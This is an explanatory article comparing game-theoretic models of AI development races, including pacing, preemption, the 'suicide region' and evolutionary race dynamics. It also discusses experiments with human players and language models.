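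Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, track their internal work. The calculation probably understates the value of doing so, because it treats an internal model as harmless and useless until deployment. If internal models can cause a disaster, or if a firm can use them to speed up its own research, secret racing adds danger earlier and may produce a larger lead.

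### If a firm can stop only once

The firms in that model can pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), instead models two firms that race until they decide to stop permanently. It has no safety threshold. The hazard depends on the level of the technology and lasts until both firms have stopped, after which they keep the profits from what they have built.

Each firm compares the hazard with the rate at which further development would raise its own profit. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither continues past the point where the hazard exceeds that rate for two equally advanced firms. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

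With the same exponential profits as before and a hazard that starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, both firms stop at a capability of ln(α/λ₀)/κ. If α is 2, λ₀ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, they stop at about 6.0. Doubling α raises the stopping point only to 7.4, while doubling κ lowers it to 3.0. The firms always stop at some point because the hazard keeps growing while the growth rate of profit stays the same. How soon they stop depends much more on how fast the hazard grows than on how fast profit grows.

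In this example, a monopolist would stop at the same point, so competition causes no extra danger. Competition does add danger if the firms divide a market according to who is ahead. With one set of values in the paper, two firms that always split the market equally stop at a capability of 1.0, but the frontier reaches between 1.9 and 3.5 if their shares depend on their relative capability.

Stopping together becomes harder if firms are slow to notice each other's decisions, or if they suspect that the other will never stop. *Racing to Ruin* models both problems with a hazard of 1 and a firm's own development raising its profit at a rate of 0.5. A joint stop is worth 10 times current profit, racing until disaster is worth 1.18 times, and stopping while the rival races on forever is worth 0.74 times. If the firms trust each other completely, racing forever is an equilibrium only if they take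 more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that a rival has stopped.

If the firms don't fully trust each other but each notices immediately when the other stops, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks there is at least a 4.7 percent chance that its rival is rational. Below that threshold, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. The threshold is low because a joint stop is worth much more than racing. If the hazard were 0.51, barely above the growth rate of profit, the threshold would be about 18 percent. The firms need less trust to stop as the danger grows past the gain from development.

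Faster detection can also make things worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If firms take more than about 2.3 units of time on average to learn that a rival has stopped, both can agree to stop at the same moment. With a shorter delay, each firm does better by racing on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the delay is below about 0.56 units. At delays between 0.56 and 2.3 units, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement between rivals that barely trust each other.

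Fudenberg and Koh end by considering danger that continues after every firm has stopped developing. If a dangerous system is permanent and safety research never catches up with it, stopping only keeps the hazard from rising further. Equally advanced firms then stop when the growth rate of profit from their own development is at most the hazard's rate of increase divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard.

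Firms may keep racing at a high level of danger when they would stop at a lower one. They stop when the yearly rise in the hazard, divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate, exceeds the growth rate of profit. Suppose development raises profit by 20 percent a year and firms discount at 10 percent. If the hazard is 10 percent a year and rising by 6 points a year, the ratio is 0.06/0.2, or 30 percent, and the firms stop. If the hazard is 50 percent and rising just as fast, the ratio is 0.06/0.6, or 10 percent, and they race on. Firms in great danger already expect to lose most of their future profits, so additional danger costs them little.

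If the hazard grows exponentially, firms never stop when it grows no faster than the profit from their own development. If it grows faster, they stop once it is high enough. With profit growth of 30 percent, hazard growth of 40 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, they would stop at a hazard of 30 percent a year. So when stopping can't remove the existing hazard, whether firms stop depends on how fast the hazard grows. If a pause eventually makes the technology safe, a high hazard is enough to justify restraint even if it stays constant.

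### Waiting in order to learn

Another reason to hold back is to learn how to use a technology safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing for a strategic advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

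Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is enmity in Armstrong's sense and is always below 1.

If two equal rivals both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each, where e is enmity. Suppose that deploying the weaker version now has a 50 percent chance of ending the race, including a 5 percent chance of disaster. Ending the race avoids the expected loss of e/2 from waiting, so the expected gain from deploying is 0.5 × e/2, and the expected loss from disaster is 0.05. Both states therefore wait if enmity is 0.2 or less. If the loss from a disaster grows faster than the winner's margin, enmity falls, and rivals that would have deployed early may wait instead. Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster.

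However, making the technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster per attempt, both states wait, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version at every stage. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

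This differs from the result that faster safety research favours pacing because safety improves in different ways in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research raises the threshold faster, so firms lose less by staying below it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, reckless deployment itself becomes less dangerous. The closest equivalent in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a lower hazard above the threshold, which also favours racing.

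The laggard's behaviour also depends on enmity. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is unlikely to succeed, the laggard waits until it catches up, and the race becomes more dangerous when it does. If enmity is high and the technology is likely to succeed, the laggard deploys the most powerful version it has, because it would probably lose otherwise. In that case, catching up makes it more cautious, because it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can be the leader that refuses to hold back, because it has a profitable lead to protect. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can still win outright by gambling.

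The main results also hold when the model has more than two players or when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and they mostly hold when no level of knowledge is completely safe.

### What the results depend on

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. If every additional rival lowered a firm's profit at the same rate β, n firms that paced together would each give up only (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β) in growth. With four firms, the lower cutoff in the second row of the table would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, so all four would prefer joint pacing to joint racing. A leader pacing alone would still give up (1 − g)α. More rivals might therefore make joint pacing more valuable without making any firm more willing to pace alone. This only compares payoffs, and Fudenberg and Koh don't prove that four firms could sustain joint pacing. In *Racing to Ruin*, they extend the upper limit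 on the frontier to more than two firms, provided that each sees the others stop immediately.

The more important assumption is that each step beyond the threshold adds no more hazard than the last. Without it, faster safety research can favour racing. For example, if the hazard rises with the square of the distance beyond the threshold, racers face a tiny hazard when the threshold moves almost as fast as they do, because they stay near it. As the threshold's speed approaches theirs, the hazard falls faster than the growth they would lose by pacing. The proof that there is a single point of no return also uses this assumption. The assumption excludes a danger that is minor at first and then accelerates, which is what people fear from AI systems that improve themselves.

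The model also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A race might take researchers and computing power away from safety, which would lower g and raise both cutoffs. More capable AI might instead speed up safety research. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't put resources into safety, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms divide their resources between safety and speed.

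For comparing how fast the prize and the harm grow, the model's most important assumption is that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. The loss therefore grows at the same rate as the prize, and the model can't represent either one outgrowing the other. Only the probability of disaster can change the balance between them.

Suppose instead that a firm's owners also care about other losses, which they value at a fixed multiple k of the firm's future profits. The hazard h then counts as h(1 + k). In the second row of the table, pacing becomes possible once k reaches two thirds, and racing stops being an equilibrium once k is above about 1.2. But if the value of those other losses is fixed while profits grow, k shrinks, and firms that would have paced early may race later. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, no increase in the shared loss deters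 anyone.

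## Models in which a larger shared catastrophe does not deter racing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), the finance scholar David Tan argues that even a terrible risk wouldn't slow AI developers down if the catastrophe hits every player and a rival may deploy first. He starts from real options theory, which studies when to make an irreversible investment. In that theory, a firm usually has a reason to wait, and the reason gets stronger as mistakes become more expensive. Many people expect a terrible enough risk to slow AI developers in the same way.

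### Leading, following and the term that drops out

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The state that deploys, the leader, pays an investment cost I. Its AGI has a value V and turns out safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. If it isn't, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

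leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Tan expects S to be about zero, because he thinks the first AGI would give its owner military, geopolitical and economic dominance.

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss, (1 − π)D. A state choosing between leading and following compares one payoff with the other, so the loss cancels out. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV − I, and a state would rather lead than follow if V is above

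I / ((1 − 2S)π).

This is the preemption threshold, and D doesn't appear in it. A state that only wanted to know whether deployment was worth its cost would compare leading with a payoff of zero. It would deploy if V were above the survival threshold,

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π),

which rises with D. If V lies between the two thresholds, each state would rather deploy than follow, although it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

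The table gives the thresholds for an investment of 1, a 0.9 chance of safe deployment and no share for the loser. The last column gives the value at which deployment would benefit the two states combined, so it counts D twice.

| Catastrophe cost D | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Threshold for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112.2 | 223.3 |

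Suppose AGI is worth 5. If the shared damage D is 100, the leader expects −6.5 and the follower −10. If D is 1,000, they expect −96.5 and −100. In both cases, leading is better than following by 3.5, but each state would be better off if nobody deployed.

A larger catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy sooner in this version of the model. It widens the suicide region from above, because some deployments that would have been worth their cost no longer are. If the loser gets nothing, the region exists whenever D is above zero. If the loser gets a quarter of the value, D has to be above 5 in this example. (Tan prints a different condition, and he subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when he states that the region widens, but his formulas support the result.)

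The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability does not fully cancel, because an unsafe AGI also destroys the leader's prize. If the chance of safe deployment fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.1 to 2. This is a weak deterrent compared with the survival threshold's rise from 12.2 to 102 when D is 100.

The loss from a catastrophe can cancel out even if the two states value it differently. Each state compares its own payoff as leader with its own payoff as follower, so the loss cancels out as long as its rival's failure would hurt it as much as its own failure would. If a state lost 110 from a failure as leader and 100 as follower, its preemption threshold would double to 2.2. One of Tan's remedies, making whoever deploys an unsafe system financially liable, works by creating such a difference.

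In *Nuclear fallacy*, a Lowy Institute version of the argument for general readers, Tan adds that states see guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high probability of catastrophe. His equations don't include this loss. A follower whose rival deploys safely gets zero, the same as if nobody built AGI. If defeat gave the follower a payoff of −5 instead, the preemption threshold would fall from 1.1 to −3.9, and a state would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it. The equations therefore understate the pressure that his text describes. But the belief that defeat is worse than a high probability of catastrophe would be a reason to race even without the cancellation, and the algebra can't show that governments hold it.

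### The saviour premium

So far, both states have had the same chance of deploying safely. If a state thinks that its own chance is higher than its rival's, D comes back into the comparison, but as a reason to race. With no share for the loser, the advantage of leading is

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival)).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the expected harm a state thinks it prevents by deploying before a more careless rival does.

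Suppose a state puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.85. At a D of 100, the premium is 5, which is more than the investment of 1, and the preemption threshold falls to −4.4. The state would deploy an AGI even if it brought no benefit, because it would expect to lose 11 by deploying and 15 by letting the rival go first. At a D of 1,000, the threshold is −54.4. The threshold falls below zero once D passes 20, a fifth of its value in the table. Above that level, a safety advantage of five percentage points is enough for the state to deploy without a prize.

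By the same formula, a growing catastrophe would deter a state that thinks its rival is safer, because it would rather have the rival deploy. If the state put its own chance of avoiding catastrophe at 0.85 and its rival's at 0.9, its preemption threshold would rise from 7.1 at a D of 100 to 60 at a D of 1,000. Tan considers only the state that thinks itself safer, which is somewhat reasonable because few developers claim to be less careful than their rivals.

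His examples are three heads of AI companies. By his account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that his firm needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a correction to misaligned competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described AGI led by the United States as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's argument fits the formula least well, because the fear of an authoritarian winner is about who gets the prize and would remain even if both sides' systems were equally safe.

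Each of two rivals can believe it is the safer one, though at most one can be right. If each puts its own chance of deploying AI safely at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.85, but the true chance is 0.85 for both, each races to prevent a catastrophe that its own deployment is just as likely to cause.

This is why Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow the race. If the disaster only raised the states' estimates of D, the preemption threshold would not change between equally safe rivals and would fall for a state that thought itself safer. He allows that a disaster could help if it led governments to change the payoffs. A state whose own system caused the disaster might also lower its estimate of its own safety from 0.9 to 0.8 while still putting its rival's at 0.85. At a D of 100, its threshold would then rise from −4.4 to 7.5.

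### Why this model and the pacing models disagree

Tan compares AGI with nuclear deterrence, where he agrees that a greater catastrophe restrains both sides. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. It strikes first only if the value of victory is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. With I = 1 and D = 100, this threshold is 12.2 when π is 0.9, and 910 when π is 0.1 and the enemy can almost certainly retaliate.

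If the loser gets no share, the nuclear formula is the same as the survival threshold for AGI. Deterrence and the suicide region therefore differ only in what a state gets by waiting. Tan sets this payoff to zero in the nuclear case and, because he assumes that somebody will deploy AGI, to −(1 − π)D in the AGI case.

The importance of that assumption shows if the rival's deployment is only probable. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys when this state holds back, and suppose that if neither deploys, both get zero. Holding back then costs q(1 − π)D in expectation, and the state deploys if V is above

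(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold at D = 100 | Threshold at D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112.2 |

The cancellation is complete only in the top row. With a 10 percent chance that the rival also holds back, a tenfold increase in D raises the threshold more than fivefold. So a catastrophe that grows much faster than the prize would eventually deter a state that was almost certain its rival would deploy.

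The table probably understates the value of waiting, because safety improves with time in Tan's model. The chance of safe deployment is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning. Doubling the research time would raise that chance from 0.9 to 0.99, cutting the risk of catastrophe tenfold. But the preemption threshold compares leading and following at the same date, so neither state can gain from the extra research.

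The catastrophe cost also cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game when the rival is already racing. With the stakes from the earlier example, joining the race beats holding back by 16, whether the catastrophe cost is 20 or 200. Their game also includes the case where the rival holds back, which Tan's game leaves out. In that case, the full cost counts against racing.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, keeps both columns of the payoff table and reaches the opposite conclusion from nearly the same arithmetic. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. Building alone is worse than that once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from doom. This threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend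 on how much a side would lose by coming second.

The post's threshold is the same as Tan's survival threshold, apart from the investment cost. With a 10 percent risk and a D of 100, the break-even prize is about 11 in both. Tan describes the region below it as a suicide region, while the post describes it as a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which a joint pause is an equilibrium. Both can be right, because an assurance game also has an equilibrium in which both sides race, and D cancels out of each side's decision there too. They disagree about whether each side can still be led to expect restraint from the other.

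Tan says he differs from Abraham and colleagues because they describe the time before the race begins, when players can still choose whether to cooperate, while he describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default and not by a choice that anyone can deter.

A race being under way isn't enough to make the cost of catastrophe cancel out of a firm's decision. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model are also racing, but the danger still restrains them. It depends on how far the leading firm is above the safety threshold, so a leader that slows down makes its own future safer. In Tan's model, the danger arrives all at once with the first deployment, and its probability is the same whichever firm deploys. The follower's situation in Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to that of the firms in Tan's model, since its own progress adds no danger while it is behind.

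Fudenberg and Koh even treat the shared loss as protection. If one firm pauses, the other can slow down without losing ground, and has a selfish reason to, because a disaster would end its profits too. From this they derive a minimum payoff for each firm in every equilibrium, which they use to set an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The proof requires fairly impatient firms that start level on the threshold, and safety research that moves at more than half the speed of a racing firm.

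Roussel and colleagues' result falls between the two. In their model, a state that considers a catastrophe costly enough pauses even while its rival races on. Pausing can still reduce the risk because a state that pauses and wins anyway has a safe system. If the winner's system were equally dangerous whether it had raced or paused, as in Tan's comparison of leader and follower, no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a state pause.

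### Evidence that would tell which assumption fits

Much of the disagreement is about whether a rival would deploy regardless, and the rival's technical progress is one kind of evidence on that question. Tan accepts that if a leader had reliable proof that its rival couldn't deploy for a long time, it would go back to weighing the danger against the prize, even inside the suicide region. He expects the pressure to race to return near the end, when a laggard may launch an unsafe system in self-defence if it learns that its rival is almost ready. His model therefore fits two rivals that are both close to deployment much better than a race with a clear leader and years to go.

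Rivals' past responses to restraint are another kind of evidence, and probably the more useful one. If competitors slowed down after a leading developer did, or depended on the leader's published methods and models to make progress, q would be well below 100 percent. Tan points out that China and the United States accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of existential risk, as his model predicts. But states would also have accelerated if they thought the danger was small, or if they were in an assurance game and distrusted each other.

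The record of accidents could help show where the danger comes from. If accidents happen during training and internal testing, and become less frequent when the leading developer slows down, the danger comes from advancing the frontier, and the leader can reduce it directly by slowing down. If systems stay harmless until some developer gives one wide powers, and the risk at that point is the same for every developer, Tan's single moment of danger is the better description. Whether a second system adds risk also matters. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent all later ones, so only the winner's system needs to be safe. Its author notes in a reply to a comment that if the loser's system could also cause doom, pausing could become the best choice whatever the rival does.

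Outside tests of rivals' systems and precautions could remove the saviour premium. If tests showed that two rivals that each thought themselves safer were equally safe, neither would have a reason to deploy first for the world's sake. If both had a 0.9 chance of deploying safely, each one's threshold in the example with a D of 100 would rise from −4.4 back to 1.1. That is still far below the 12.2 at which deployment becomes worth its risk, so both would still have a competitive reason to race.

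## Short races and long races

Tan expects the pressure to race to return when a rival is almost ready to deploy. The effect of the time remaining depends on what developers earn in the meantime. A prize that comes only at the end of the race is small compared with years of ordinary income if the end is far off, but it may be almost all that matters if the end is near. Researchers have analyzed this with two kinds of model, one in which strategies spread by imitation and one in which AGI may arrive in any round.

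Evolutionary game theory models a population in which each player follows some strategy and occasionally compares its earnings with another player's. The more the other player earns, the more likely the first is to copy it, so successful strategies can spread without players calculating their best move. How well a strategy does depends on how common the other strategies are. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023), the field began in 1973 with John Maynard Smith and George Price's mathematical account of animal contests.

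### Two teams and a finishing line

The Anh Han of Teesside University and three colleagues applied this method to AI in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019), which models a population of 100 development teams that compete in pairs to dominate some field through AI. The journal version (2020) adds that belief in such a race can make it real.

A race is W steps long, and in each round a team plays safe or unsafe. A safe team pays c for precautions and advances one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. Each round, the two teams also divide an income b from their existing products in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins the prize B, and teams that finish together split it. A team that always plays unsafe has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has won. A team that plays unsafe half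 the time has half that risk. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then loses its income for that round.

Some teams always play safe, some always play unsafe, and conditionally safe teams start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In the main version of the model, a team that compares itself with one earning 10 more per round has a 73 percent chance of switching to that team's strategy.

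Han and colleagues distinguish two regimes by comparing the prize divided by the length of the race (B/W) with the income teams earn along the way (b). In the early regime, B/W is far larger than b, so teams care almost only about finishing first. In the late regime, B/W is far smaller than b, and teams care mostly about that income.

### The three zones of a short race

In the early regime, two safe teams finish together after W rounds, and each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe teams also split the prize but finish s times as fast, so each earns sB/2W per round if it avoids disaster. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff if 1 > s(1 − p), or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/s.

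For safety to spread, the probability of disaster, p, must be higher. Han and colleagues ask which of two strategies earns more against an even mixture of both, because that one is more likely to take over the population. Suppose a team races one safe rival and one unsafe rival separately. If the team is safe, it wins half a prize against the safe rival and nothing against the unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it wins a whole prize against the safe rival and half a prize against the unsafe one, s times as fast, and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Safety earns more if 1/2 is greater than (3/2)s(1 − p), so p has to exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

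If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows one team's earnings per round for a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps, leaving out the small income along the way.

| Probability of disaster | Both safe | Only this team unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Both unsafe | Game | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
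| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | Assurance game | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | Assurance game | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone. Every team there races and earns more than if all had held back, so a rule against racing would make the teams poorer. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, teams learn to be safe without a rule. In the dilemma zone between them, unsafe teams take over although all would earn more by being safe. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in this zone.

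The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67 and an assurance game from 0.67 to 0.78. Imitation still favours racing in the assurance game, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets nothing.

Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because by the time a conditionally safe team copies its unsafe rival, the rival is half a step ahead and stays ahead. Inspections don't help much either, since a caught team loses a share of an income of 4 while chasing a prize worth 100 per round. More rivals make the dilemma worse. With five teams, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the rest.

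Han and colleagues also consider a disaster that destroys the winnings of the unsafe team's rivals. In a short race, this doesn't move either boundary, because a safe team that has already lost the prize has almost no winnings left to destroy.

### When the finish is far away

The same formulas give the boundaries for a race of any length. The next table uses a prize of 10,000, an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a speed of 1.5, and assumes no inspections.

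| Steps in the race (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Mutual safety pays better if p is above | Conditionally safe teams displace unsafe ones if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 50% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 49% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 45% | 44% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 40% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 37% | 70% |
| 100 | 100 | 34% | 77% |

As the race gets shorter, mutual safety becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of disaster, but safe teams need a higher probability to survive. The two thresholds cross at about 9,000 steps, close to the 10,000 at which Han and colleagues place the change of regime. Teams can be too reckless for their own good in races shorter than the crossing point and too careful in longer ones. If the probability of disaster is 40 percent and the race has a million steps, conditionally safe teams take over and earn about 1 per round, although two unsafe teams would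 earn about 1.2 each. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

There are three reasons to be very cautious about that conclusion. In a long race, the teams in the model gain by saving the cost of safety. They don't gain from faster innovation, because two fast teams divide the same income of 4 as two slow ones. "Social welfare" in the model is the teams' average earnings, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. The probability p also covers the whole race, however long it is, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a danger that lasts longer is more likely to strike.

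Part of the result also comes from how the model treats conditionally safe teams. A team that copies an unsafe rival cuts corners in almost every round, but the model leaves the risk of disaster out of its payoff. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold in the last column would never fall below the one beside it, and without inspections teams would never be too careful. The zone of excessive caution also shrinks until it disappears in the extension where a disaster destroys the rival's winnings too.

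Inspections can still make teams too cautious. If inspectors catch unsafe teams half the time, always-safe teams spread in a very long race even when the risk of disaster is tiny, although teams would do better if they all raced whenever the risk is below 33 percent. The case for promoting risk-taking is therefore mainly a case against strictly inspecting technology that is fairly safe and far from any decisive prize.

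In both regimes, a team loses only its winnings in a disaster. The loss therefore grows at the same rate as the prize, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. B doesn't appear in either boundary of the early regime. Once a race is short, only the probability of disaster, the speed gained by cutting corners or the number of rivals can move it from one zone to another. A larger prize matters only because it can turn a long race into a short one. Multiplying B by 100 has almost the same effect on the thresholds as dividing W by 100.

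There is some reason to assume that the team that causes a disaster bears the loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, argues that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, while nuclear powers are generally less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals. But developers killed in a catastrophe would lose more than their winnings, and the model can't show what happens if that larger loss grows faster than the prize.

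### Unequal networks, sanctions and pledges

In the basic model, every team is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead place always-safe and always-unsafe teams on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. The results barely change on a grid where each team competes with four or eight neighbours. But unsafe development becomes much less common, in both short and long races, on a scale-free network, where a few teams take part in many races and most in only a few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a minority of its participants.

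Teams in this study differ in how many rivals they have, not in wealth or skill. That may describe the wider AI industry, where some companies operate in many markets and others in one. But the handful of laboratories at the frontier all compete with each other, so they are probably closer to the basic model, in which the dilemma is strongest.

Punishing unsafe teams also has a drawback. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises two later studies by the group. Sanctions on every unsafe team reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but also suppress beneficial risk-taking in the innovation zone. When teams can choose whether to pledge safety, and only those that break the pledge are sanctioned, unsafe behaviour drops in the dilemma zone without this side effect. A regulator would then need to know less about which zone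 the race is in, which is useful because, as Han notes, data on the risk and on the gain from taking it are usually missing early in a technology's development.

### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play this race in pairs for money. The payoffs per round came from the model, with an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and a speed of 1.5. A race lasted nine rounds on average and the prize was 100, or about 11 per round, so it was closer to a short race than a long one. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

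The researchers preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no significant difference, although the prize was the same in both groups. The risk people accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their play either.

One reason may be that a player can win this race with very little recklessness. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent, and the rival always plays safe. A player that also always plays safe has an expected payoff of 59. A player that cuts corners once wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10 percent, for an expected payoff of about 99. So even a very high maximum risk doesn't make always playing safe the best reply.

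The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who started unsafe also tended to continue. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices, and then barely (p = 0.048). These analyses were all exploratory, and a player's moves depend on the whole history of the race, so the results don't establish causation.

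Domingos and Han also added a fourth strategy to the evolutionary model, one that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. With strong imitation, always-unsafe players dominate at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the new strategy dominates at 60 percent, and conditionally safe players dominate at 90 percent. To match what people did, the researchers had to make imitation much weaker and random changes of strategy more common. People's choices changed much less with the level of risk than those of the model's ideal population.

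Language models are a poor substitute for people in this game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several models play it with two to five players. Models that chose the unsafe option about equally often reacted differently to risk, to their rivals and to being behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs. Rewording the task without changing the game could change the models' later moves. Pham and colleagues warn against treating such play as strategic before checking that the models understand the game, so the results are weak evidence of how AI developers would behave.

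### An AGI that may arrive in any round

Han and colleagues fix the number of steps in the race. In the repeated version of their game between two countries, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive by chance in any round. In each round before then, each country receives an interim return that depends on whether it and its rival are racing. When AGI arrives, the game ends and the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, in which a country benefits from breaking mutual restraint if the gain from racing exceeds the shared catastrophe cost.

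Suppose each country chooses one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

a/(1 − a) × (gain from racing − catastrophe cost) < interim benefit of restraint.

The interim benefit is what a country earns per round when both hold back, minus what it would earn by racing alone. If a is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, the fraction a/(1 − a) is about 0.05 when a is 5 percent and 1 when a is 50 percent. This fraction multiplies the gap between the gain from racing and the catastrophe cost, so the gap matters more as AGI gets nearer, whichever is larger.

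On average, (1 − a)/a rounds pass before AGI arrives, and a country collects the interim benefit in each one. The table compares two cases. In the first, the gain from racing is 48, the catastrophe cost is 40, and restraint earns 2 more per interim round than racing. In the second, the gain is 16, the cost is 20, and racing earns 1 more per interim round than restraint.

| Chance of AGI per round | Average rounds before AGI | Case 1: interim benefit of restraint, against 8 from racing at the end | Does restraint hold? | Case 2: interim cost of restraint, against 4 saved at the end | Does restraint hold? |
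|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 38 | Yes | 19 | No |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | Yes | 9 | No |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | Break-even | 4 | Break-even |
| 33% | 2 | 4 | No | 2 | Yes |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | No | 1 | Yes |

In the first case, restraint fails once the chance of AGI passes 20 percent per round. In the second, restraint becomes possible only after that point, because the final cost of catastrophe is larger than the final prize for winning and carries more weight as AGI approaches.

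Abraham and colleagues list distant AGI as one condition that makes cooperation easier, because the returns earned before it arrives then matter more. This is true only if those returns favour restraint. For companies that sell access to their models, they may well favour racing, since a better model attracts customers straight away. If so, restraint is harder when AGI is far off, and is possible only if the cost of catastrophe exceeds the gain from racing by the time AGI is near. If racing also has the larger final payoff, restraint fails however far off AGI is.

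The threat of retaliation can change these results. Suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. A country that breaks the agreement is then ahead for only one round, so it gains from racing only if AGI arrives in that round, but it risks the full cost of catastrophe. If racing brings the same interim return whatever the rival does, both countries in the first case would hold back until the chance of AGI passed about 84 percent per round, instead of 20 percent.

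This depends on each country noticing within one round that the other has started racing. If neither could ever tell, the threat would deter neither, and the threshold would return to 20 percent. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis face a similar limit when they can't see each other's internal models.

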